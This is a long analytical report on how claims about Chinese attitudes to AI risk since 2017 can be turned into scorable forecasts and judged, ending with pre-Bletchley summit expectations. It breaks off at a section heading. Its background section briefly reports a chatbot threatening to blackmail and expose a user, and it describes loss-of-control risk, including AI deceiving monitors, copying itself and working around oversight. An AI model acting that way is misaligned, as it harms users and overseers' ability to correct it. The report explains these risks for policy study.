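# How judgments about Chinese attitudes to AI risk have held up since 2017

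## Background: the judgments, the people judged and the events that test them

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in artificial intelligence by 2030. American fears of losing an AI race to China began that year, as did a long series of public statements about what the Chinese think of the technology's dangers and what they would do about them. Some of these statements come from scholars who study Chinese policy documents, others from executives seeking contracts or officials defending their budgets. American officials have relied on them when deciding whether to talk to the Chinese government about AI and which chips to let China buy. Many of the statements are specific enough to compare with what happened afterwards.

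### Frontier AI and the loss of control

Most of the argument is about *frontier AI*. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines it mainly as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Because that standard rises as the technology improves, a frontier model from 2023 is ordinary by 2026. The declaration distinguishes deliberate misuse of these models from "unintended issues of control", and people disagree most about the control problem.

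*Loss-of-control risk* is the danger that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and that they cannot correct or stop it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version of a leading chatbot that threatened to blackmail and expose a user. The system was "misaligned", because nobody intended that output, but this was not loss of control, because its developers could still change it or switch it off. Loss of control begins when there is "no clear path to regaining control", as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it.

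Bengio and colleagues divide the risk into three parts. A system would need capabilities such as deceiving the people who monitor it or copying itself to new machines, a tendency to use them against human wishes, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. An agent with access to cloud computing, for example, has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes "active" loss of control, in which a system works around human oversight, from "passive" loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI because their competitors do or because they trust it.

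Experts disagree about how likely any of this is, and the evidence has been shifting. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. By August the Singapore document pointed to early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems were an imminent concern. Chinese statements therefore have to be interpreted in light of when they were made. Silence about loss of control in 2018 is much weaker evidence of indifference than silence in late 2026 would be.

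### Reading attitudes from the outside

Foreigners cannot watch China's leaders deliberate, so they must infer the leaders' views from speeches, rules, new institutions and diplomatic acts. Nearly all of these can be interpreted in more than one way.

China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration does not show that its government feared AI. Sheehan (2024) observed in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that the text imposed no new requirements and that Chinese officials had long worried about exclusion from international rule-making.

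Guidance documents raise the question of who they are written for. In September 2025 two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. This non-binding document recommends "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, asked whether it was diplomacy or domestic planning. An official English translation suggested a foreign audience, but the regulators launched the framework at a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations meetings that followed, and the first version had quickly led to Chinese technical standards. Sheehan and Singer judged that the audience was mainly domestic, which they think makes the text more likely to reflect what Chinese specialists really believe.

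Institutions can be just as opaque. China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025 and described it as the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Months later, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that there was little public reporting on it.

Private conversations between leaders are harder still. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contains that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

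### Who "China" is

At least four groups can stand behind the word.

- **Top leaders:** Xi and the Communist Party leadership, who speak on AI seldom and in compressed phrases.
- **Ministries and regulators:** several of them compete to lead on AI governance. The Ministry of Science and Technology has sponsored ethical principles, while the CAC writes binding rules, mostly about online content.
- **Scientists:** among them Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a winner of the Turing Award, and Gao Wen of Peking University, who has lectured the Politburo on AI. They sit on advisory bodies, and Sheehan credits them with more influence over policy than their American peers have.
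- **Companies:** DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and others. They work under pressure from the party-state without being simple instruments of it.

Someone might have said in the summer of 2024 that "China is doing serious research on the safety of frontier AI". This was true of the universities, where research groups were publishing on how to make advanced models robust and keep them aligned with human intent, but false of the leading companies, which, unlike their American counterparts, published little such work. Anyone scoring the statement for China as a whole could therefore have marked it true or false, whichever they preferred.

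Scientists also disagree among themselves. In 2021 Gao co-wrote a paper warning that a self-improving AI would lead to catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures. At Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2024, he described human-level general AI as a distant prospect, while Yao and Zhou Bowen, the head of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab, called for an urgent shift of research toward safety. Gao's two positions are compatible, since a danger can be both grave and distant, but a reader who knew only one of them would misjudge him.

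Ideas travel between the groups. The blog post *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* assumes that not all policy comes from Xi, and that scientists' views therefore offer clues to future policy. For example, in September 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry called for AI to always remain under human control. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used nearly the same words in October 2023, and Xi used them again with Trump in Shenzhen.

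### One word for "safety" and "security"

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". In English, "safety" suggests accidents and machines that behave in unintended ways, while "security" suggests hackers, spies and, in a Chinese official text, threats to the political order. Translators have to choose between the two, and CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, explained in a note to its English version of a draft Chinese AI law that the translator had done so case by case.

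English-language reports of the Shenzhen meeting translated one of Xi's phrases in two ways. The official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against 人工智能安全风险 ("AI *anquan* risks") and keep AI under human control. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) translates the phrase as "safety risks". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which credits the state news agency Xinhua, uses "security risks". An American who reads "safety risks" may conclude that Xi shares the worries of AI safety researchers, while one who reads "security risks" may think of cyberattacks. Only the clause about human control, which is much the same in both reports, narrows the meaning.

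The choice between "security" and "safety" in translation can hide concern about runaway machines. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) presents a Chinese think tank's white paper under the title "AI Security", though its historical introduction runs from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The choice can also suggest such concern where there is little. A Chinese standard for generative AI, which CSET translated as a "safety" document, lists more than 30 risks, including biased algorithms, leaked personal data and wrong answers about China's political system. Alex Colville of the China Media Project examined a set of standards released in March 2025 and found that violations of "core socialist values" came first in a list of 31 risks. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions to check for such faults. A tally of Chinese documents that mention "AI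 safety" would include all these rules.

Context sometimes settles what *anquan* means, at least in part. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the party leadership that sets economic and social policy, called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. Sheehan concluded from the clause's position that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public, not censorship. The clause followed passages on disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosafety, while a separate section dealt with AI-generated content. It remained unclear which threats the leaders meant. An official explainer mentioned jobs and privacy, while a later article in the party newspaper *People's Daily* referred to "frontier safety technology".

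### Three families of judgment

**China will shun safety diplomacy.** Safety diplomacy means talks, summits and joint texts between governments about the dangers of AI. In the Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety organization based in Beijing, said that after the release of ChatGPT, influential people presented AI as a zero-sum contest and argued that China did not care about the risks or was unlikely to act on them. If this pessimistic view is right, there is little point in inviting Beijing to talks, and the United States and its allies should write the rules themselves. The "entente strategy" that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, set out in 2024 fits this view but does not depend on it. Under that strategy, allied countries would build AI quickly, deny their rivals advanced chips, and later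 offer them a share of the benefits with conditions. Ng and her colleague Brian Tse disagreed with the pessimists and thought international coordination was quite possible.

**China sees only a race.** The race-only claim is that China's leaders see AI only as a contest for power and give its dangers no weight. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the wider race story through a decade of lobbying. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at roughly human level) and that his company needed billions in public money. One official later decided this was a sales pitch. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, cited China's progress and asked for tighter export controls and a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's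 AI spending. Alex Karp of Palantir and Alexandr Wang, then at Scale AI, used the rivalry to argue for military AI while their companies won defense contracts. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, wanted a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power to stay ahead. The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation.

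People have used the same story to justify contradictory policies. Under Joe Biden it was used to justify keeping American chips out of China, and under Trump also to justify spreading American technology as widely as possible. Nvidia, which makes the chips, has used it to argue against export controls. Transformer's article attacks the race story, and its author discloses that the publication's main funder also paid for some of the groups she describes, so her choice of quotations is not neutral. Moreover, the claim that China is racing doesn't imply that its leaders ignore the dangers, and several of the people above are on record only with the first claim.

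**China is afraid of AI and will restrain itself.** The convergence claim is that Chinese concern about severe AI risk has come to match or exceed Western concern, or that it will lead China to hold back. Most people who hold this view are China specialists or work in AI safety. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw "a surprising consensus" on safeguards when Chinese companies signed a safety pledge in December 2024. The view supports dialogue and technical cooperation, which Senator Bernie Sanders urged in 2026 on a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists. The China Media Project objects that ten of the pledge's 17 signatories also contributed to the standards that put political security first, and probably understood "safety" in that sense.

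Saying that China is concerned about AI risk is different from saying that it will show restraint, and people who make the first claim often don't make the second. Sheehan saw mounting evidence of Chinese concern in 2024 but added that the leadership feared falling further behind the United States at least as much. A year later, Sheehan and Singer wrote that Beijing still gave development more weight than risk. The three families of judgments also don't divide people into rival camps. Clark's remark and Amodei's call for tighter chip controls come from the same company, and a person can agree with both without contradiction.

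### Dates

Sheehan gives most of the dates for Chinese events up to July 2024, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists the three Trump–Xi meetings of 2026.

- **July 2017:** The State Council publishes its New Generation AI Development Plan.
- **September 2021:** The science ministry's expert committee issues ethical norms for AI.
- **2022:** The CAC brings in China's first AI-focused regulations, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.
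- **October 2022:** The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **October 2023:** Xi presents the Global AI Governance Initiative.
- **1–2 November 2023:** China joins the Bletchley Declaration.
- **March 2024:** Chinese and Western scientists, meeting in Beijing, recommend red lines for AI development.
- **May 2024:** American and Chinese officials hold talks on AI in Geneva.
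- **May 2024:** Zhipu AI signs the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
- **July 2024:** The Third Plenum calls for oversight of AI *anquan*.
- **September 2024:** Chinese standards bodies release the first AI Safety Governance Framework.
- **November 2024:** Biden and Xi, in Lima, affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **December 2024:** Seventeen Chinese companies sign a safety pledge.
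- **January 2025:** Trump revokes Biden's AI order on the day DeepSeek releases its R1 model.
- **February 2025:** China launches the China AI Safety and Development Association.
- **February 2025:** Paris hosts the third AI summit.
- **26 July 2025:** China announces its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai.
- **15 September 2025:** Framework 2.0 appears, a date given by Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*.
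- **November 2025:** Xi promotes a World AI Cooperation Organization at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea, as reported in Liberal.gr's *Ο Σι Τζινπίνγκ θέλει η Κίνα να αποτελέσει «αντίβαρο»*.
- **February 2026:** India hosts the AI Impact Summit.
- **March 2026:** China releases its 15th Five-Year Plan.
- **May 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Beijing.
- **21 September 2026:** China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports exchanges on AI during economic consultations.
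- **26 September 2026:** After a summit in Washington the two governments announce a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.
- **11 November 2026:** Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) carries Bessent's statement that the dialogue now exists.
- **19 November 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen.

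## How to turn a statement about Chinese attitudes into something that can be scored

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years asking experts to predict political and economic events and then checking their answers. He did this because, as he explained in *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of his book *Expert Political Judgment* (Tetlock, 2005), political arguments reach an impasse when each side insists on scoring its own performance. He asked many experts many questions about many cases and scored them all by the same rules.

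Most statements about Chinese attitudes to AI come from speeches, op-eds and podcasts, and the speakers chose words to suit the occasion. A scorer has to supply afterwards what Tetlock settled beforehand. The work has seven steps:

1. Find the original text and its date.
2. Decide whether it is a forecast, a description, a warning or advice.
3. Name the actor whose attitude is in question.
4. Fix a deadline.
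5. Write the resolution criterion, the rule for which observable event would make the statement true or false, without using later knowledge.
6. Choose the deciding evidence.
7. Give a verdict.

"China does not care about AI safety" is a good test case. Even the first step of scoring it is difficult, although it sounds like a plain statement of fact and several people report having heard it.

### Finding the speaker and sorting the statement

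Tse (2025) quoted the sentence as "China doesn't care about AI safety—so why should we?" in the Time magazine op-ed *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, published on 13 August 2025. He attributed it to American policy and technology circles but named nobody. His colleague Kwan Yee Ng had also named nobody when she described the same opinion to the Carnegie Council. The host of The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Chinese AI* reported hearing it at a conference in Berkeley, where technical staff from leading AI developers joined the discussions. His account is the best evidence that real people hold the view, because he heard it himself, but he gave it while introducing an interview with Tse.

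All three reports of the claim therefore come from people who reject or doubt it, and two of the three work for the same organization. One can recognize an attack on an unpublished view because only its opponents state it, and they quote it without naming a speaker. The view may well be common, since people say things at conferences that they would never print. But a scorer can then test only the proposition, and should not take points from any named person or camp for it.

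The sentence combines a description with advice. "So why should we?" recommends a policy, which can be wise or foolish but not true or false. The host also heard in Berkeley that "China will never slow down their AI development", which is a forecast. A single slowdown would refute it, but it can't be confirmed, however many years pass without one.

Warnings also need separate treatment. The China Media Project mentions forecasters who think a race between rival powers to build AGI could end in catastrophe within five years. A claim that something "could" happen is compatible with any outcome, and people who heed a warning may prevent what it describes. Five years without a catastrophe wouldn't show that the forecasters were wrong unless they had said how likely one was.

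Some statements look like forecasts but are too vague to be proved wrong. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) wrote that the China AI Safety and Development Association's handling of domestic and geopolitical difficulties "will shape conversations on frontier AI risks". It is hard to imagine how that could turn out false, though the line comes from a summary and wasn't meant to be scored. A quick test is to ask a supporter and an opponent of a statement to describe an event that would refute it. If neither can, or if both later claim the same event as confirmation, the statement was too vague.

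### Naming the actor and fixing the date

Tse answered the claim with several pieces of evidence. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said at Davos in January 2025 that nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. In April, Xi chaired a Politburo study session on AI and warned of "unprecedented" risks. The national emergency plan lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. Regulators require safety assessments before the release of generative AI and had recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant products. China issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined, and the number of Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety more than doubled in a year.

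The list mixes leaders, regulators, standards bodies and scientists. The growth in papers shows that researchers care, but it is weak evidence about the Politburo. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Tse counted about 31 Chinese groups that had published several papers on AI safety, so the claim that China does not care is plainly false for part of its scientific community. He also described a survey in which the Chinese public thought that AGI might threaten human existence but still wanted it developed, because they considered the risk largely controllable. If "China" means the public, it would be wrong to say either that China does not care or that it is afraid.

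If the speaker named no actor, the fairest choice is usually whoever has the power to do what worried them. People use this sentence in arguments about whether America can risk regulating AI, which suggests choosing China's leaders first, then the companies that train the largest models.

A description applies to the day someone made it. Tse's version dates from 13 August 2025, so later events don't count for or against it. This excludes the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which came out 33 days later. One could argue for including it, because officials must have been drafting it in August. A strict cut-off is cruder, but harder to manipulate to get a preferred result.

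Forecasts without a date are harder to score. Sometimes the context supplies one. For example, if someone opposes inviting China to a summit because they think it won't come, the deadline is the summit's opening day. When the context doesn't supply a date, the scorer can pick one and say so, or leave the forecast unscored until some event refutes it.

### Writing the criterion as if the outcome were unknown

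Anyone who scores an old statement already knows what happened next, and this knowledge affects which tests seem reasonable. *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth's classic experiment on this problem, studied how people remembered their own predictions about President Nixon's 1972 trips to Peking and Moscow. According to a training text from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, 119 people gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of each trip. After the trips, the experimenters asked them to recall or reconstruct their numbers as accurately as they could. Their memories had shifted toward what actually happened. According to *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight* (Bernstein et al., 2016), people who had thought Nixon was unlikely to meet Mao later remembered thinking it likely.

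Scientific American's *The perils of hindsight judgment* describes experiments in which Fischhoff told some people to ignore what they knew of the outcome, and they couldn't, although they believed they had. People who knew the outcome also judged the parts of the story that fitted it to be the most relevant. This is a serious danger in judging Chinese attitudes, because there are so many speeches and guidance documents that some will seem to foreshadow almost any outcome.

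The bias also distorts learning. The essay *Hindsight bias* quotes Fischhoff as arguing that people who underestimate how much the past surprised them subject their own rules of thumb to "inordinately weak tests" and so find little reason to change them.

The best protection is for rivals to agree on a test in advance. Dan Gardner and Tetlock, in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), saw no reason why reasonable people could not do this even for hypotheses with ideological stakes. It is too late to do this for statements that are already years old, but the scorer can take the wording of the test from publications that predate the outcome. The scorer can also show the statement, without its author's name, to someone who doesn't know the later history and ask what would refute it. It also helps to write the criterion for the opposite claim at the same time, because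 a standard that seems fair for an opponent's view may seem harsh for one's own.

Hindsight usually shows in a criterion that refers to something nobody was discussing at the time. For example, it would be a mistake to judge a 2018 remark by whether China signed the Bletchley Declaration. A fair criterion would be whether China joined any intergovernmental text on the dangers of AI.

The criterion must also specify which dangers count. With a word as broad as *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, that choice alone can determine the score.

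### The ladder of evidence

Acts generally reveal more about an actor's attitude when the actor gives up money, freedom of action or reputation to do them. The acts that people cite in arguments about China can be roughly ranked by how much the actor gives up.

**Remarks** require the least sacrifice from the speaker. They show which ideas a person in that position may express, and a change in official vocabulary can be an early sign of a change in policy. They cannot show how much the speaker would give up. Some remarks about safety are mainly about a rival. For example, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong's 2026 commentary on a Tsinghua University website, treats Anthropic's cautious release of its Mythos model as a claim to moral superiority and a symptom of flaws in American AI governance. The text is better evidence of competition over reputation than of fear. A remark counts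 for more when it embarrasses the speaker's own side.

**Signatures** put a country or company on record, so breaking a promise later has some consequences, though often small ones. The China Media Project notes that many frontier AI companies have dropped the safety commitments they made at international summits. Wanting a place in the talks is reason enough to sign a text that creates no new obligations, such as the Bletchley Declaration.

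**Institutions** need staff, money and continuing attention, and they can outlast the official attitudes that led to their approval. But a new body may exist chiefly to represent a country abroad. The title of the paper by Singer and colleagues indicates that the founders of China's AI safety association were some of the country's top AI thinkers, so its existence is stronger evidence of their views than of the Politburo's. Its budget, staff and published tests would show more than its launch did.

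**Binding rules** restrict what companies may do, and enforcing them shows that the state will accept some commercial loss. But the rules don't show which danger the state had in mind. This is a serious difficulty with China's many rules on online content.

The highest level is **forgone capability**, where an actor could have built, bought or released something powerful but didn't. If danger is the reason, this is among the best evidence of worry about AI. The Cognitive Revolution's host saw an example in China's refusal to buy Nvidia's H20 chips after the Trump administration had made them available. He argued that a country in an all-out race would take every chip it could get. The refusal is evidence against an all-out race, but it is poor evidence of worry about AI, because a government that wanted customers for Huawei's chips or distrusted American hardware would also have refused.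 The host conceded that a hidden agenda was possible.

His example illustrates the general error of inferring a belief from an act that has other motives. One can detect it by asking whether an actor with the opposite attitude would have done the same thing. If so, the act doesn't help show which attitude the actor holds, however much the actor gave up to do it.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a scorer starts with a 50% probability that Beijing fears losing control of AI. Suppose also that a fearful government would sign a non-binding declaration 95% of the time, and an indifferent one would sign 80% of the time to be included in the talks. A signature then raises the probability of fear to only 54%, since 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 0.54, while a refusal to sign would lower it to 20%. If a fearful government would publicly halt a training run 10% of the time and an indifferent one 1% of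 the time, a halt would raise the probability of fear from 50% to 91%, but the absence of a halt would lower it only to 48%.

Failing to take an easy step is stronger evidence about a government's attitude than taking it. The reverse is true of a large sacrifice. Even a worried government would seldom make one, so its absence is only weak evidence of indifference.

### Three versions and their verdicts

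There are four possible verdicts. A statement *held up* if events met its criterion and *failed* if they contradicted it. It *held up in part* if it made two or more claims and only some of them came true; a near miss does not count. Sheehan's judgment of August 2024, that safety had risen among Beijing's priorities but remained tied to geopolitical competition, makes two claims and needs a criterion for each. A statement *cannot be scored* if no faithful criterion could show it to be wrong or if the deciding evidence isn't public. Where a forecaster gave a probability, a Brier score can supplement the verdict.

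No one has claimed the statement "China does not care about AI safety" as their own, so we cannot settle its wording by asking what its author meant. The table gives three reasonable versions, all with a cut-off date of 13 August 2025.

| Version | Testable wording | Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | The Chinese state does not make companies check AI products for safety. | Fails if a binding rule required checks before release and regulators had enforced safety rules against products. | Failed |
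| Control | China's top leaders give no weight to the loss of human control over AI. | Fails if they had both named this danger and adopted a measure obliging someone to act against it; holds up in part if they had done only one of these. | Held up in part |
| Restraint | No Chinese authority or leading developer has given up AI capability for fear of losing control. | Fails if there is one public case of a delayed, limited or cancelled frontier system with this danger as the stated reason. | Held up |

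The assessments and product removals on Tse's list are enough to refute the regulation version. That version is also the easiest to refute, because any *anquan* rule counts against it, including a rule against political content. Someone whose claim was about runaway machines would object, with some justification, that this evidence doesn't address it.

Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative provides the words for the control version, because it called for AI to remain under human control. A matching obligation is harder to find. The Third Plenum's call for AI oversight didn't specify the threats, and Tse's description of the emergency plan doesn't specify which kinds of AI accident the plan covers. Xi's agreement with Biden in Lima on human control of nuclear launch decisions comes closest, and a scorer who counted it as an obligation would change the verdict to "failed". But it was an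 affirmation that created no enforceable duty, so "held up in part" seems the better reading.

The restraint version held up because no public case is known that meets its criterion. Tse had good reason to cite one but cited assessments, standards and papers, and the podcast's host could offer only the H20 chips. A company might have delayed a model without announcing it, and a single well-documented example would overturn the verdict. The verdict also doesn't support the rest of the sentence, "so why should we?", because that question compares two countries and answering it would require applying the same test to American developers.

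The three verdicts differ even though the country, the date and most of the evidence are the same. A writer can make the sceptics look ignorant by reporting only the regulation version, or vindicated by reporting only the restraint version. The control version is probably closest to what people at an AI conference in Berkeley would mean.

### Which statements get scored

Scoring each statement fairly still gives a false picture if the statements are a biased sample. Striking misses are easier to remember than successes. Suppose an analyst made 100 judgments about China and got 80 right. If readers remember half of the misses and one in twenty of the successes, they recall ten misses and four successes. The analyst's failure rate then appears to be 71% rather than 20%.

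A scorer who collects quotations about China from headlines will find many bold claims and few qualified ones. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* reports that overconfident forecasters tended to be more prominent in the media. Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who know many small things and qualify their claims. Hedgehogs were wrong more often, but they "tend to provide better sound bites", as Tetlock put it in WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*.

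When statements are chosen by someone who already knows how they turned out, the collection usually consists almost entirely of failures, or draws nearly all its failures from one camp. Choosing by a rule before looking up any outcomes avoids this. The rule could be to take every testable sentence about Chinese attitudes in a fixed set of journals and hearings over a fixed period. It should cover modest statements such as "Beijing will go on talking but commit to little", which are dull to quote but often right.

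### What experts say after a miss

Tetlock also found that few experts simply conceded when he showed them they had been wrong. LeCompte lists the seven defences in the book: the test was unfair, an unlikely shock intervened, it nearly happened, it will still happen, nobody can predict such things, it was the right mistake to make, and it was bad luck. These defences helped people keep their opinions. Bayes' theorem, the rule for adjusting a probability to new evidence, gives the amount by which people should change their confidence after a wrong forecast. Hedgehogs made 19% of that change and foxes 59%. If the rule required a fall in confidence from 80% to 40%, a typical hedgehog would have lowered their confidence by less than eight points.

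Diplomatic outcomes are often partial, so forecasters are tempted to claim they were almost right. Someone who predicted that China would reject a joint text might point out that it had insisted on weaker wording. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, notes that experts often claimed a near miss for themselves, but almost none would excuse a rival whose predicted event had not occurred. Partial credit is legitimate only if the scoring criterion allowed for it beforehand and opponents can claim it too. According to LeCompte, when Tetlock tried awarding partial credit, it narrowed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes, but only implausibly generous amounts could close it.

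A forecaster who says "only the timing was wrong" turns a failed forecast into an open-ended one. Some of Tetlock's hedgehogs said that his questions covered too short a period and that long-run trends would prove them right. Collins points out that they came from opposing ideological camps, so most of them had to be wrong about the long run as well. Likewise, people who say that China will eventually drop its pretence of concern and people who say that its fear will eventually prevail cannot both be right. A forecast that has not come true by its deadline is scored as failed, and the speaker can make a new one with a new date.

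Tetlock's main example of "the right mistake" was the Iraq war. Supporters of the invasion admitted that they had overestimated Saddam Hussein's arsenal but said that underestimating it would have been worse. An American official who had exaggerated Beijing's indifference to AI risk could argue much the same, and so could an advocate of dialogue who had exaggerated Beijing's concern. The argument might be a reasonable defence of a policy if one error really does more harm than the other, but it concedes that the belief was mistaken, so the belief should still be scored as wrong.

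When people arguing about China complain that a test was unfair, they often change the standard of evidence. Pessimists raise it. When China signs a declaration, they reply that signing is easy, and when it founds an institute, they say that only binding rules count. Optimists lower it, accepting an encouraging speech when they had expected restraint. Each objection may be correct on its own, but the speaker is shifting the standard if they didn't say what evidence would count until they knew the result.

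Such defences are sometimes true, since luck and outside shocks do spoil good forecasts. Tetlock relied on asking many questions so that these accidents would average out. The record of statements about Chinese attitudes to AI is far smaller, and most people appear in it only a few times, so one good or bad verdict is weak evidence about a person's judgment.

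## Scoring expectations about summits and joint declarations

Summits are the easiest part of the record to score. The host sets the date in advance, then publishes a text and a list of the governments behind it, so the scorer rarely has to guess at a deadline. Applied to a summit, the pessimistic view that China will shun safety diplomacy can mean three things:

- **China will not come.** This fails if a Chinese government delegation attends any official session.
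- **China will not sign.** This fails if China appears among the governments behind the main joint text.
- **China will not join testing arrangements.** This fails if China enters a scheme in which governments test AI models together or share their methods for doing so.

These need separate verdicts because a government can attend without signing, or sign a declaration and stay out of the testing.

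### The weeks before Bletchley

The British government announced in June 2023 that it would host the first global summit on AI safety. The early argument was mostly about whether to invite China. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, held an expert workshop on what the summit should achieve. *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, by Garfinkel and Heim, reported that several participants saw a "fleeting opportunity" to include China. They reasoned that the G7 and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, would leave China out by default, and that Beijing was more likely to accept rules it had helped write. One participant thought China's presence would make the summit less productive. Nobody in this account predicted that China would refuse to come.

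At RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, Huw Roberts agreed with most of the workshop. In his contribution to Hüsch's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, he listed Japan among the opponents of inviting China, argued that safety measures would fail without China's agreement, and urged the organizers not to leave it "largely sidelined". Until October, much of the uncertainty about China's participation was over what Britain would allow. In September, according to Global Times' *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023), the Guardian had reported that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was considering keeping Chinese officials out of half of the summit for fear of spying.

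In mid-October the Biden administration tightened its controls on advanced chips, which gave Beijing a reason to stay away. On 26 October Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden confirmed that China had accepted the invitation and said, "We do expect them to come." Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, had written to ask him to withdraw it. HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit* quotes her as saying that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control", and that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a meeting. Sunak defended the invitation that day but was slightly more cautious than Dowden, telling reporters that he could not say with "100% certainty" that the Chinese would be there (The Independent, *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak*, 2023).

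Doubts about whether China would attend lasted almost until the summit opened. On 30 October, Chatham House called Chinese attendance "uncertain" in *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) and thought Beijing was leaving itself room to withdraw at the last minute, particularly because of the new chip controls. A day later, Harley (2023) named Vice Minister of Science and Technology Wu Zhaohui as the likely head of the delegation in *UK's AI summit*. He was due to bring people from the foreign ministry, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent. Global Times noted that evening that China itself had announced nothing.

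### Doubts are not forecasts

There is no known named, dated forecast that China would stay away from Bletchley. Chatham House described a possibility but gave no probability. Truss predicted that China would break its promises, which assumes that it would attend and make some. Her prediction is hard to score because the summit's declaration contains almost nothing specific enough to break.

A doubt like Sunak's can't be graded as a forecast, because anyone who puts the chance of an event below 100% can truthfully decline to promise it. If Sunak privately thought attendance 90% likely, his Brier score would be (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, which is excellent. If he thought it 60% likely, his score would be 0.16, not much better than the 0.25 he would get by always forecasting 50%. His remark is consistent with either probability. As the host, he also had a motive to hedge, since a broken promise of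 Chinese attendance would have embarrassed him and needless caution would have done him no harm.

No question found on forecasting platforms covered whether China would attend the UK's AI Safety Summit. The nearest was Metaculus' *Will top institutions participating in the UK's global AI Safety Summit*, which was about whether those institutions would make concrete and meaningful commitments. It resolved "No".

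This report therefore records the expectation that China would not attend as a reported doubt that proved wrong, but cannot attribute it to anyone.

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, recalled that some people had opposed inviting China and others had said "we could never get an agreement with them", and concluded: "Both were wrong." The summit disproved only the second claim, which was a forecast, and Sunak did not name anyone who had made it. The first group had given advice, which China's attendance cannot refute. Truss, for example, wanted Britain to work with allies and distrusted Chinese promises, and China's signature does not show that she was wrong on either point.

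Some forecasts made before the summit can be checked, or nearly so. Dowden's expectation held up, as did that of Alex Krasodomski of Chatham House, who told Harley that he didn't expect any binding commitments. On 29 September, in *Why the UK AI Safety Summit will fail to be meaningful*, Keegan McBride (2023) of the Oxford Internet Institute called the summit unlikely to produce "any meaningful or long-lasting international commitments". No government took on a legal duty at Bletchley, which favours him. But the governments agreed to hold more summits and to support a scientific report on AI safety, and both the summits and the report were still going in 2026. Whether he was right depends on what counts as "meaningful", which he didn't define, so his forecast cannot be scored.

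### What China did on 1 and 2 November

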